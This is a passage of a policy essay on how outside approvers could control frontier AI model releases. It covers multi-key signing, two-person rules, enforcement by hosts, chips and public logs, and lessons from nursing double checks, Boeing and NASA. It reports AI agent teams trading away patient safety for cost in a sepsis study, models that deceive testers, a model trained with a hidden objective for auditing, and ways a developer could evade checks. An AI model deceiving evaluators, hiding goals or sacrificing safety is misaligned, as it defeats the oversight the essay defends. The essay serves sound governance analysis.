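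These figures also describe an outside thief who starts with no keys, whereas a developer that wants to release a model over an approver's objection already has its own. If the developer holds two of the three keys, it can satisfy the 2-of-3 rule alone, and the approver can't stop the release. Giving one key each to the developer, the approver and a third party is better, but the developer and the third party can still release the model without the approver. A party's consent is necessary only when all the other parties together hold fewer keys than the threshold.

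To keep working when a key holder is missing, an approval requirement therefore needs two groups of signers. The developer and the approver could hold three keys each, and the server could require two signatures from each group. An outside thief would have to steal two keys from each group, which has a probability of 0.00725², or about 0.005 percent. To forge approval, a developer would still need to steal two of the approver's three keys. Absences would block a release if either group could not find two signers, which has a probability of 1 − 0.972², or about 5.5 percent.

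| Arrangement | Outside thief can sign | Absences block release | Who can release without the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key, held by the developer | 5% | 10% | The developer |
| 2-of-2, one key each | 0.25% | 19% | Nobody |
| 2-of-3, developer holds two keys | 0.725% | 2.8% | The developer |
| 2-of-3, with one key for a third party | 0.725% | 2.8% | The developer and the third party |
| Two of the developer's three keys and two of the approver's three | 0.005% | 5.5% | Nobody |

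The master key for the internet's naming system, which computers use to check that a web address leads to the right place, is a working example with many outside participants. According to btw.media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*, ordinary use of the key requires the credentials of three of seven officers. With the same assumed probabilities as before, a thief would succeed 0.38 percent of the time and absences would block signing less than 0.02 percent of the time. A larger group can therefore protect against both theft and absences better than 2-of-3, provided the seven officers are independent.

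The key is stored in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that never connect to a network and can destroy the key if they detect interference. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the community representatives who take part, describes a formal ceremony in which outsiders watch the signing, partly to maintain public trust. btw.media warns that "ritual can imitate control", since a solemn procedure can impress people while the same few people keep the authority. Anyone inspecting an AI developer's signing arrangements should therefore ask first who holds the keys.

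### Who can replace the key holders

The Update Framework, a published design for securing software updates, divides signing among four roles. Each role can have several keys and its own threshold for how many of them are needed to sign. The design grew out of work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, the programs that install and update software.

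| Role | What its holders sign | Possible use for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of trusted keys and thresholds for every role | Deciding who counts as an approver |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of files that users may install | Listing the approved versions |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Preventing a mixture of old and new approvals |
| Timestamp | A frequently renewed statement of the latest snapshot | Revealing that someone is withholding newer lists |

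A user's device checks the lists in order and counts at most one signature per key towards each threshold, so nobody can reach a threshold of two by signing twice. If a list lacks enough valid signatures, the device discards it and abandons the update. The application receives the file only after the file has passed every check.

The roles are separate because their keys face different risks. An automatic process uses the timestamp key all the time, so it has to stay on a connected computer, where it is easier to steal. A thief can do little with it. The keys that determine what people install should stay offline. If thieves collect enough root keys, "safely recovering from it is nearly impossible", according to the specification, because the thieves may already have installed malicious software on users' machines.

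The targets role can delegate part of its work to another group. For example, a developer could let an outside approver use its keys to approve weights, and keep control of help pages and other harmless files. But the delegating role keeps its authority and can cancel the delegation at any time by signing a new list. An approver with only delegated keys is in much the same position as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2024, which the company's board could have dissolved.

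The approver therefore needs some control over the root keys too. The Update Framework makes this possible by requiring a new root list to carry enough signatures from both the old root keys and the new ones. If the old list required two signatures and the new one requires three, the new list needs two from the old group and three from the new. A developer who holds fewer old root keys than the old threshold cannot remove the approver by publishing a new list.

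The design also prevents the reuse of old approvals. Every list has an expiry date, after which devices reject it, and a device will not accept a list older than the one it already has. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from quietly returning to a model that the approver had withdrawn. The approver could also give its consent for six months at a time. In The Update Framework, an expired list blocks only new updates, and software already on the machine keeps running. For expiry to stop a model already installed, an AI server would have to repeat the check whenever it loaded the model. A service in use would then eventually shut down if the approver did not renew its consent, which is a serious risk if the approver is an understaffed agency.

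### Two people under the same orders

Armed forces have applied similar rules to people for decades. Two-person integrity means that no one may be alone with a critical item or perform a critical act alone. The definition quoted in NIST's *two-person control* requires at least two authorised people to constantly watch the material, each able to spot an incorrect or unauthorised procedure.

The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-101* (2020) sets up "no-lone zones" around nuclear weapons and critical parts, where nobody may be alone. Both members of a two-person team must have passed a reliability programme, completed safety training and learned the task's requirements. Two people with only interim certification may not form a team, and the guard controlling entry to a zone may not act as the second person for somebody inside. Personnel must report a violation if a lone individual had the opportunity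 to tamper with a weapon, even if there is no sign that they did. During some maintenance at missile sites, two combination locks secure a door, and no one on the team may know both combinations.

Engineers can also build a two-person rule into equipment. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser on the Titan II missile, which would launch only if two people turned their keys at the same time. The key switches were too far apart for one person to reach both.

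The military treats its cryptographic keys in much the same way. *Two-Person Integrity*, a page from a training manual, requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone handles key material. The safe has two combination locks, and no one may have the means to open it alone.

For model weights, a company can require a second employee to approve any request to read, copy or replace them. An employee who has been bribed, or whose password has been stolen, then cannot take the weights or put an untested version on the servers alone. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced two-party authorisation for access to weights, as part of stronger security for its most capable model at the time. The Air Force standard suggests that the second employee needs enough knowledge to recognise a suspicious request and enough time to examine it, and someone who approves thirty requests in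 a morning probably has neither.

myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, a copy of one of NIST's security controls, recommends rotating these duties to make collusion harder. It also advises caution where safety may depend on an immediate response. A developer could therefore require two people to release a model and let either of them switch it off.

Requiring two people to act does not provide a second opinion on whether a release is wise. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) starts from the principle that only the president may decide to use US nuclear weapons. Its safeguards must prevent deliberate launches except under emergency war orders or "when directed by competent authority". Two missile officers who receive a genuine order are supposed to turn their keys together. The second officer is there to prevent a rogue colleague from launching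 without an order, and is not expected to reconsider the president's decision.

Two employees who answer to the same chief executive can stop an engineer from releasing a model without permission, but if the chief executive orders the release, both will probably approve it. The company could truthfully say that two people must authorise every release even if one person made all the decisions. Separating release authority requires a key holder whom the chief executive cannot instruct, promote or dismiss.

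### Who runs the check

Any arrangement of keys depends on a machine that runs the check and acts on the result. The Update Framework explicitly leaves the handling of some errors to the software that uses it. On an AI company's own servers, the company's engineers write that software, so they can delete the check, replace the trust anchor with their own key, or copy the weights to a computer that doesn't run the check.

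A check under the developer's control is still worth having. It stops intruders and careless employees, though not a determined company, and bypassing it takes a deliberate act that may leave evidence for a court or regulator. When Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of its joint safety board with OpenAI, it already had the model, so a signature check would have worked only if Microsoft had chosen to leave it on.

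A cloud host is the most obvious outside enforcer. Many AI companies rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and a host can refuse to run a file that lacks an approver's signature. The technology is mature for ordinary software. Google's Binary Authorization service, for example, blocks programs without the required signatures from starting on its cloud, but the customer sets the policy and can override it in an emergency. For a host to enforce release authority, the approver would have to control the policy, and the host would need a way to recognise a frontier model that a customer had disguised or encrypted.

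Hosts are not especially impartial either. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, so each stands to lose money if a release is blocked. When Google releases a model on its own cloud, the host and the developer are the same company. A developer that dislikes one host's rules can also move to another host or build its own data centre, unless the same rules apply to all of them.

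Chips could enforce approval more directly through a feature called attestation, which NVIDIA has offered on AI chips since the H100, announced in 2022. The hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs the result with a key built in by the manufacturer. A remote computer checks the signed result and, if the software is on an approved list, sends the key that decrypts the weights. An approver that controlled the decryption key could leave the encrypted weights in the developer's data centre, where they would be unusable without its consent.

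This plan has a large gap. The developer has already had the unencrypted weights, because it trained the model, unless training also took place inside locked hardware. The developer must also run the model to train and test it before anyone can judge whether it is safe, so a chip that ran only approved models would prevent the evaluation on which approval depends. The check fits better at the point where customers' requests reach the model, where it would control public release but not internal deployment.

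Someone with physical access can also attack the hardware, and a developer with its own data centre has that access. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described TEE.fail, an attack that used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered secret keys, including some that processors use to certify which software they are running.

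In 2021, NVIDIA sold a graphics card designed to mine Ethereum at about half speed, but within weeks the company accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit. In a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed stronger controls inside AI chips. They found that much of the basic technology exists but needs hardening against attackers. Attestation is a commercial product, but a chip that enforces a regulator's decision against its owner is still a proposal, and it would not affect chips that companies already have.

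Another approach is to record signatures in a public log, a list that anyone can read and whose operator cannot secretly change or delete old entries. Sigstore, a free signing service, does this, which is why it calls them "transparent signatures". Anyone watching the log could notice if a developer signed and logged a version that the approver had never seen, but the log would not show that a developer had run a model without signing it.

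A public log can keep something from being used only when other people's software rejects whatever is not in the log. Since 2018, Google's Chrome browser has warned users away from sites whose new security certificates do not appear in public logs. Apple went further in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. The phone sends a request only to a server that can prove it is running software listed in a public log. A similar system could make customers' devices refuse any model without an approver's signature. This would protect customers who want protection, but someone who wanted the unapproved model would use a different program.

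| Enforcer | How a developer could get around it | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Switch the check off | Tools for signing and checking models are available now |
| Cloud host | Change the policy, disguise the model or move elsewhere | Mature for ordinary software; needs adapting for outside approval of models |
| Chips | Use older chips, tamper with the hardware or keep an unencrypted copy | Attestation is on sale; chips that enforce approval are a proposal |
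| Public logs | Run the model without logging it | Mature for websites; available for model signatures |

The most promising combination with current technology is a host that the developer does not own, hardware attestation to show what the host is running, and a log that records every approval. The developer would then need another company's help to evade the check, and would be more likely to leave evidence. But the developer would still have its original copy of the weights, and only a legal duty, with inspectors who can look for unapproved servers, could cover that copy.

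### Copies that anyone can run

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, none of these enforcers can control all the copies. IBM's *Signature verification*, the instructions for its signed Granite models, instructs downloaders to install a program and type a command naming the IBM identity they expect, but the model will run even if they skip this check. An optional check suits IBM's purpose because downloaders who are worried about forged copies have good reason to use it. It would not stop someone who wants to run a forbidden model, because they can simply skip it on their own computer.

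A cloud host could refuse to run a published model that had failed review, but users could run it on their own computers. A lock built into chips would prevent this only if nearly every suitable chip in the world had it. Recognising the model would also be difficult. People routinely round off a model's weights to make it smaller, or train it a little further for a new task. Either change gives the files new hashes, so a list of banned hashes would miss the altered copy even though it behaved much like the original. A rule that allowed only approved hashes would block the altered copy, but it would also block every harmless model that someone had modified.

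For open-weight models, the approver's consent therefore has to come before publication. A developer could keep the finished weights in storage that can't be opened without the approver's key, and the websites that distribute models could require the approver's signature before accepting an upload. These measures would prevent a hasty release, and perhaps one by an employee acting alone, but not a leak like Stable Diffusion's. Each additional place where a model is stored for an approver to examine is also another target for thieves.

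## Does a second approver catch what the first one missed?

Cryptographic keys can guarantee that an outside approver agreed to a release, but the approved model may still be dangerous. A second approval protects the public only when the approver notices a defect the developer missed. Experience with hospital nurses, aircraft and medical devices suggests that this happens less often than one would expect from two separate checks.

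### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose a developer misses 20 percent of the serious defects in its models, and an approver, who has less time with each model, misses 30 percent. If the approver is equally likely to miss a defect whether or not the developer caught it, their errors are independent, and 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6 percent, of the defects get past both. In that case, the approver catches 70 percent of the defects that the developer missed.

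Errors are usually correlated, because a defect that is hard for one reviewer to see is often hard for the other too. If *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the errors, the share of defects that both miss is:

*ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

With a correlation of 0.5, the share of defects that both the developer and the approver miss is 0.06 + 0.5 × √(0.16 × 0.21), or about 15 percent. The approver still catches 70 percent of all defects, but only about a quarter of those the developer missed. An approver whose errors were independent of the developer's could miss three quarters of all defects and protect the public just as well.

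| Developer misses | Approver misses | Correlation | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No approver | None | 20% |
| 20% | 30% | 0 | 6% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 15% |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 10% |
| 30% | 30% | 0.5 | 19.5% |

In the bottom row, the developer tests less thoroughly because it expects the approver to find whatever it misses. The developer's miss rate rises from 20 to 30 percent, and the public faces almost the same risk as it would with no approver.

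Shared tests are enough to produce a correlation of this size. If the standard tests cannot reveal 14 of 100 serious defects, a developer and an approver who both rely on those tests miss all 14. If the developer also misses 6 of the other 86, the approver misses 16, and those errors are independent, about one more defect escapes both, for a total of about 15. An approver who repeated the same tests perfectly would reduce that total only to 14, while one with a different test that revealed half of the hidden defects would reduce it to about 8.

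Shared test data has a similar effect. If both sides draw their test questions from the same public collections, and the model has learned from those collections, it will do well on both sets of tests. The developer's summary is probably the worst source of shared errors, because it leaves out whatever the developer failed to notice and shapes what the approver expects.

### Two nurses and one dose

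Hospitals offer some of the best measurements of what a second check adds. Many require two nurses to verify a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it, and researchers can count the errors that get through. In an independent check, each nurse works through the prescription and dose alone, while in a primed check, one nurse tells the other some of the answers, such as the name of the drug.

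The evidence is thin. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review by Alain Koyama and colleagues, covers 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. Among 1,058 doses observed in a Finnish hospital, the odds of an error were 56 percent lower when two nurses checked. A small simulation trial showed no significant difference, and a British study measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. No study measured harm to patients.

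The largest trial, on three Australian wards for elderly patients, covered 129,234 doses over 46 weeks. Pairs of nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses, compared with 2.98 for nurses working alone. But as Koyama and colleagues point out, the researchers relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss many errors.

Johanna Westbrook, who co-wrote the review, later led a study that helps explain the weak results. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) reports that observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital give more than 5,100 doses to over 1,500 patients. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70 percent of the doses. Nurses almost always brought in a colleague for these, but they shared information in 93 percent of the checks, and only 1 percent of the checks were independent.

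Among doses for which the policy required a double check, the observers counted 72 errors per 100 doses that received one and 71 per 100 that did not. They counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's procedures as an error. The study was not randomised, so nurses may have skipped the check on easier doses, though the researchers adjusted for the nurses' experience and other differences.

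The second check seemed to help when nurses asked for it themselves. Where the policy let them choose, there were 29 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 37 without. These nurses may have asked a colleague to check because they had a specific doubt, which they could then point out.

Experiments with planted errors give clearer evidence because the researchers know what the nurses should find. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) describes a simulation in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug for 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses. Some pairs had to give a drug that needed only one nurse's check, and others had to give insulin, which needed two. With a single check, 9 percent noticed the wrong dose, compared with 33 percent with a double check. For the wrong drug, the figures were 54 percent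 and 100 percent.

The dose result could be due to chance despite the apparently large improvement, because it rests on seven successful pairs against two. The groups also handled different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with insulin regardless of the policy. Two thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose. According to Koyama and colleagues, independent checks caught both errors more often than primed checks did, and some junior nurses failed to correct a senior colleague.

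Westbrook's team published a larger simulation trial in March 2026, with 82 nurses and 640 opportunities to detect an error. Nurses working alone caught 66.3 percent of the errors, and pairs checking independently caught 77.7 percent. If the two nurses' errors had been unrelated, a pair would have missed 0.337², or 11 percent. The pairs missed 22 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.49. Because these nurses were under strict instructions to check separately, 0.5 is not a pessimistic assumption for an approver who starts from the developer's own report.

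Some of that 0.49 comes from reduced effort, which psychologists call social loafing. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26 percent more errors working alone than as the first of two checkers. For them, a second check made no measurable difference. Experienced nurses caught 63 percent of errors alone and 82.5 percent in pairs, close to the rate expected if the two checkers' misses were independent.

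Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites a US children's intensive care unit that dropped the requirement for high-risk drugs and saw no increase in errors among 4,417 patients over 40 months. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient safety organisation, disagrees with the review's reading of the evidence. Its *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* accepts that good studies are scarce but still recommends the checks for selected uses. Both sides oppose routinely double-checking everything, which may be the most useful point for AI. A frontier developer releases far fewer models in a year than a hospital gives doses in a day, so an approver has less excuse for letting the checks become a habit.

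What the second person looks for also matters. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a simulation in which nurses had to notice that a drug was meant for a different patient. They caught 15 percent of the errors with a general checklist and 80 percent with one that specifically prompted them to verify the patient's identity.

Nurses can also discuss an incorrect step together and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that could still have been corrected at the double check. All 29 reached the patient, and in 14 of those cases the nurses had discussed the incorrect step.

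Doctors have had better results from reviewing each other's cases. AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments* reports a randomised trial with 1,680 patients in six departments, where a single physician often manages a patient's care. Systematic cross-checking reduced adverse events by 40 percent. Most of the reduction was in near misses, according to Bejaimal and Cheung (2018), in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, so the effect on actual harm is less certain. Still, reviewing a colleague's handling of a whole case is closer to judging a model than confirming the dose in a syringe is.

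### Diffusion of responsibility

When several people share a task, each may assume that someone else is looking after the overall result. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with little supervision. The study gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. The agents had to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between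 safety and cost.

The teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points with two other recent models, but only 5 points and 1 point with the two least capable.

The researchers then required a reviewer to approve each piece of work before a programmer could finish it. They tried assigning each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review the work. They also tried each version with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None reliably closed the gap.

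Making one agent responsible for the finished system's safety worked better, especially when the manager also wrote down the safety requirements at the start. That agent could change any part of the program, whoever had written it. With both measures, teams did about as well on sepsis as single agents. In a separate exercise, agents wrote consulting proposals. One of the models behaved more ethically in a team than alone once the team had an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation, with authority over everyone in it.

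In transcripts of the sepsis runs, team members tested the complete program less often than single agents did, noticed less often that it would harm patients, and tried less often to fix the problem when they did notice. These three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the difference between teams and single agents. The explanation was weaker for a second programming task, a news recommender, where the Mythos teams were only 3 points worse than a single agent.

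These numbers don't carry over to human institutions. Every agent in a team ran on the same model, so a reviewer probably shared more blind spots with the programmer than a regulator shares with a company. All the models came from Anthropic, and the researchers designed the tasks to make safety and cost conflict. The agents also had no salaries, careers or legal duties, any of which could make a human reviewer more or less careful.

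The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times and changed one rule at a time, so the experiment can isolate the effect of each rule in a way that studies of real agencies cannot. Nobody in these teams was greedy or afraid of a boss, yet dividing up the work still left gaps in responsibility. The same could happen to an AI release with many reviewers. OpenAI's four embedded assessors, for example, each have a defined assignment, but none is assigned to judge whether the model as a whole is safe to release.

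### Boeing employees acting for the government

Unlike a nurse, who gains nothing by approving the wrong dose, an approver who depends on the developer may gain a good deal by approving its product.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft in two steps, much as European regulators authorise a medicine and a Qualified Person then certifies each batch. It issues a type certificate for the design, then an airworthiness certificate confirming that an individual aircraft is safe to operate. Manufacturers' employees do much of the work for both certificates under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. FAA (2026), which announces a change to Boeing's powers, describes the company's unit as "an independent group within the company that represents the FAA", but Boeing employs its members. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual Boeing engineers,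 who dealt directly with the agency. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the unit's members.

The FAA approved the design of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS acted on readings from only one of the two sensors that measure the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

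The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames the 737 MAX accidents on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It attributes the weak oversight to regulatory capture, meaning the agency had come to serve the company it was supposed to supervise. Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that the committee's Republicans called it partisan.

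Other investigations support the House report's finding that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development without sending the FAA certification documents that described the change. Some of the FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also saw signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who were doing the FAA's work. In a 2016 company survey that the House investigators obtained, 39 percent of respondents reported such pressure.

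The FAA therefore tended to make the same errors as Boeing. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS failure and react within seconds, and an approver that accepts that assumption will reach the same conclusion about safety, however carefully it checks the rest. Boeing and the FAA both maintained afterwards that the aircraft had complied with the regulations. The House committee took this as proof that the regulatory system was flawed.

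A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the individual members of a company's unit and lets it penalise a manufacturer that pressures them. The FAA must also examine the assumptions behind certain critical design features before it delegates work on them.

### Who signs for each aircraft

The FAA also took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, where it was worried about production quality. This step could not have prevented the MCAS accidents, because the aircraft that crashed had the software Boeing intended. Even a strict inspector comparing them with the approved design would have passed them.

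Government certificates did not prevent the next accident either. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. For more than four years, the FAA itself had issued every certificate for that model, so this aircraft had passed the independent approver's final check. Investigators found that Boeing had delivered it without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The cabin wall covers that area by the time an aircraft is ready for its certificate.

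An inspector at the end of the production line cannot see what workers have already covered up, and the FAA gave a similar reason for returning some of the certification work to Boeing. In September 2025, the agency announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates in alternating weeks, which would give its inspectors more time to watch critical stages of assembly (FAA, 2025). After eight months of comparable findings in Boeing's weeks and its own, the FAA let the company issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July 2026. The agency had also been raising the limit on 737 MAX production that it imposed after the panel accident, from 38 aircraft a month to 47 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

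Alternating weeks between Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors was a sensible test because both groups inspected aircraft from the same production lines. The result is good evidence that Boeing's staff were not passing obviously defective aircraft. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them with its own inspectors, and they may become less careful when nobody is making that comparison. The two groups would probably also have reported similar findings if they had overlooked the same defects.

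### The expertise that delegation brings

Defenders of delegation reply, reasonably, that Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than any official does and that the FAA could not hire enough specialists to replace them. Boeing's unit had roughly 1,500 members, and the FAA office overseeing it had about 45. Commercial flying also became very safe during the decades when the agency relied on manufacturers' employees. CAISI, the US body that tests frontier models, is short of staff too, and would learn much less about a model without the developer's help.

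This is a strong argument for letting a company's experts run tests and check that a product matches an approved design. It is weaker when the design contains something new, because nobody has the experience to know which assumptions are safe. It does not justify letting the company decide what the approver is told. The FAA needed expertise on MCAS, but it also needed someone to tell it that the software had changed.

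Delegation is also safer when the agency can take the work back. The FAA could take back the issuing of airworthiness certificates in 2019 because it still had inspectors who knew how to do it. An AI regulator that relied on developers' staff from the beginning might never have people who could do the job.

### A certifier on the manufacturer's payroll

Manufacturers in the European Union choose and pay the notified bodies that certify their medical devices. The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, had certified PIP's quality system since 1997. For years PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents.

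TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, and PIP's employees hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received them.

The manufacturer paid TÜV Rheinland, as AI developers might pay Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs), but a civil servant using the same methods would probably have missed the silicone too. TÜV Rheinland's auditors mostly examined the manufacturer's documents, on dates the manufacturer knew. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, although they had to act on signs that a device might break the rules.

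The fee probably mattered in a less obvious way, because TÜV Rheinland had no commercial reason to do more than the rules required and a good reason not to annoy its client with surprise visits. A Paris appeal court found the firm negligent in 2021, while TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it. EU law now requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits to device manufacturers at least once every five years. A frontier developer could prepare for an announced inspection much as PIP did, for example by giving assessors a version of the model with stronger safeguards than the one customers get.

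### Columbia and the cost of a launch date

The approver's budget can compromise its independence even when no private company is involved. NASA's space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged the wing at launch. Engineers had asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The accident investigation board found that engineers had been expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe, so in effect NASA had turned an approval requirement into a veto.

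NASA already had safety staff, but they depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding. The programme's managers were responsible for the schedule and the budget, and could also waive technical requirements. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would set those requirements, have sole power to waive them, and verify that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

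This authority would still have been part of NASA. The board evidently believed that an approver inside the organisation could be independent enough if it had its own funding, no stake in the launch date and control of the rules. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has no known staff of its own, meets only part of this demanding standard.

The board also wanted the technical authority to decide what counted as an anomaly, so that the people under pressure to fly could not redefine a warning as normal. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had gradually come to treat it as a maintenance issue. A final vote on each launch could not have dealt with this problem. An AI developer could similarly come to treat deception as normal if it kept releasing models that sometimes deceived their testers and nothing terrible followed.

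### Where a second approver adds most

An approver adds most when its evidence differs from the developer's. It should have some tests that the developer has never seen, and access to the raw results of the developer's tests, including those the summary leaves out. A safety case begins with the developer's argument, so an approver who reads it first can be primed to agree, like a nurse who checks a dose just after a colleague has read it out. It would be better for the approver to test the model and write down a provisional verdict before opening the safety case.

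The approver also needs a specific question. "Is this model safe?" resembles the general checklist with which nurses caught 15 percent of wrong-patient errors. An approver is more likely to notice a problem if asked whether the model could help a person with basic training make a known biological weapon, or whether any safeguard has changed since the last test. If several bodies share the questions, one of them should be responsible for the overall answer and have the power to refuse the release.

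A second approver doesn't help much if the developer checks less carefully because of it. The approver can discourage this by sending back incomplete submissions and publishing how many serious defects it found that the developer should have caught. The developer should also remain liable for harm after the approver agrees to a release, so that it cannot treat the approval as a guarantee.

Agreement between the developer and the approver is poor evidence that they have found every defect. Suppose the developer finds 80 defects, the approver finds 70, and 56 appear on both lists. A standard method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, puts the total at 80 × 70 / 56 = 100. The two lists contain 94 different defects, so about six remain. But the method assumes that the two reviewers miss defects independently. If there are 100 defects and the reviewers' misses have a correlation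 of 0.5, about 65 defects will appear on both lists and the estimated total will fall to 86. The reviewers will have found 85 between them, so they will conclude that one is left when there are 15.

Planting flaws in a model makes it possible to measure how many a reviewer misses, because somebody already knows what is there. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model requests, as a customer would, and failed. The experiment was small, but developers and regulators could repeat it with many planted flaws to learn how often a proposed approver finds what the developer's own testers miss.

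## What would a lawful system of outside approval look like?

An approver who finds a defect the developer missed still needs the legal power to block the model's release. In June 2026, US officials relied on export control law for that power. Companies, think tanks and members of Congress have proposed statutes to replace this makeshift use of export controls. They disagree most about whether a developer should need government approval before releasing a model.

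### Permission to train, then permission to release

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the most demanding design, based on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft. It would cover any model that its developer plans to train with more than a set amount of computing power.

1. Before training, the developer applies for authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable and predicts how the model's capabilities will grow, and the regulator verifies the safety and security measures.
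2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements that the model must meet before release, and the developer plans experiments to demonstrate each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card, which states the conditions for legal release, and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

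Under this design, a developer can't train or release a model if the regulator doesn't respond. Requiring permission before training matters because thieves can steal weights, and employees can use a model, long before customers see it. Settling the requirements during training also makes it harder for either side to adjust the standard to fit the results. But an unexpected capability could appear after the requirements are set, so the regulator would need a way to add to them.

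To support the aviation model, *Certified Safe* cites a count of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. The count leaves out the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because they happened abroad.

Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* examines a drug-style regulator for AI and finds that it fits poorly in several ways. The FDA approves a particular compound at a particular dose for a particular disease, but a general-purpose model has no single use. Customers may also be able to change the model with further training, so it is unclear what the regulator has approved. One company may train the model, a second adapt it and a third build the product. Reviewers also face Knightian uncertainty, meaning that nobody can put a sensible probability on the harms. Carpenter and Ezell don't reject approval altogether, but they want governments to learn from other forms of AI regulation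 while testing improves.

A deployment card partly answers the doubt about what the regulator has approved, because the approval would cover only the stated conditions, but it does not supply the missing tests. *Certified Safe* begins with a liquid medicine that killed more than 100 people after an American company sold it in 1937. The company's laboratory had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. Chemists already knew how to detect the poison, so Congress could deal with the problem by making companies submit evidence of safety, whereas an AI regulator would sometimes have to demand a test that nobody has invented.

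### How convincing must the evidence be?

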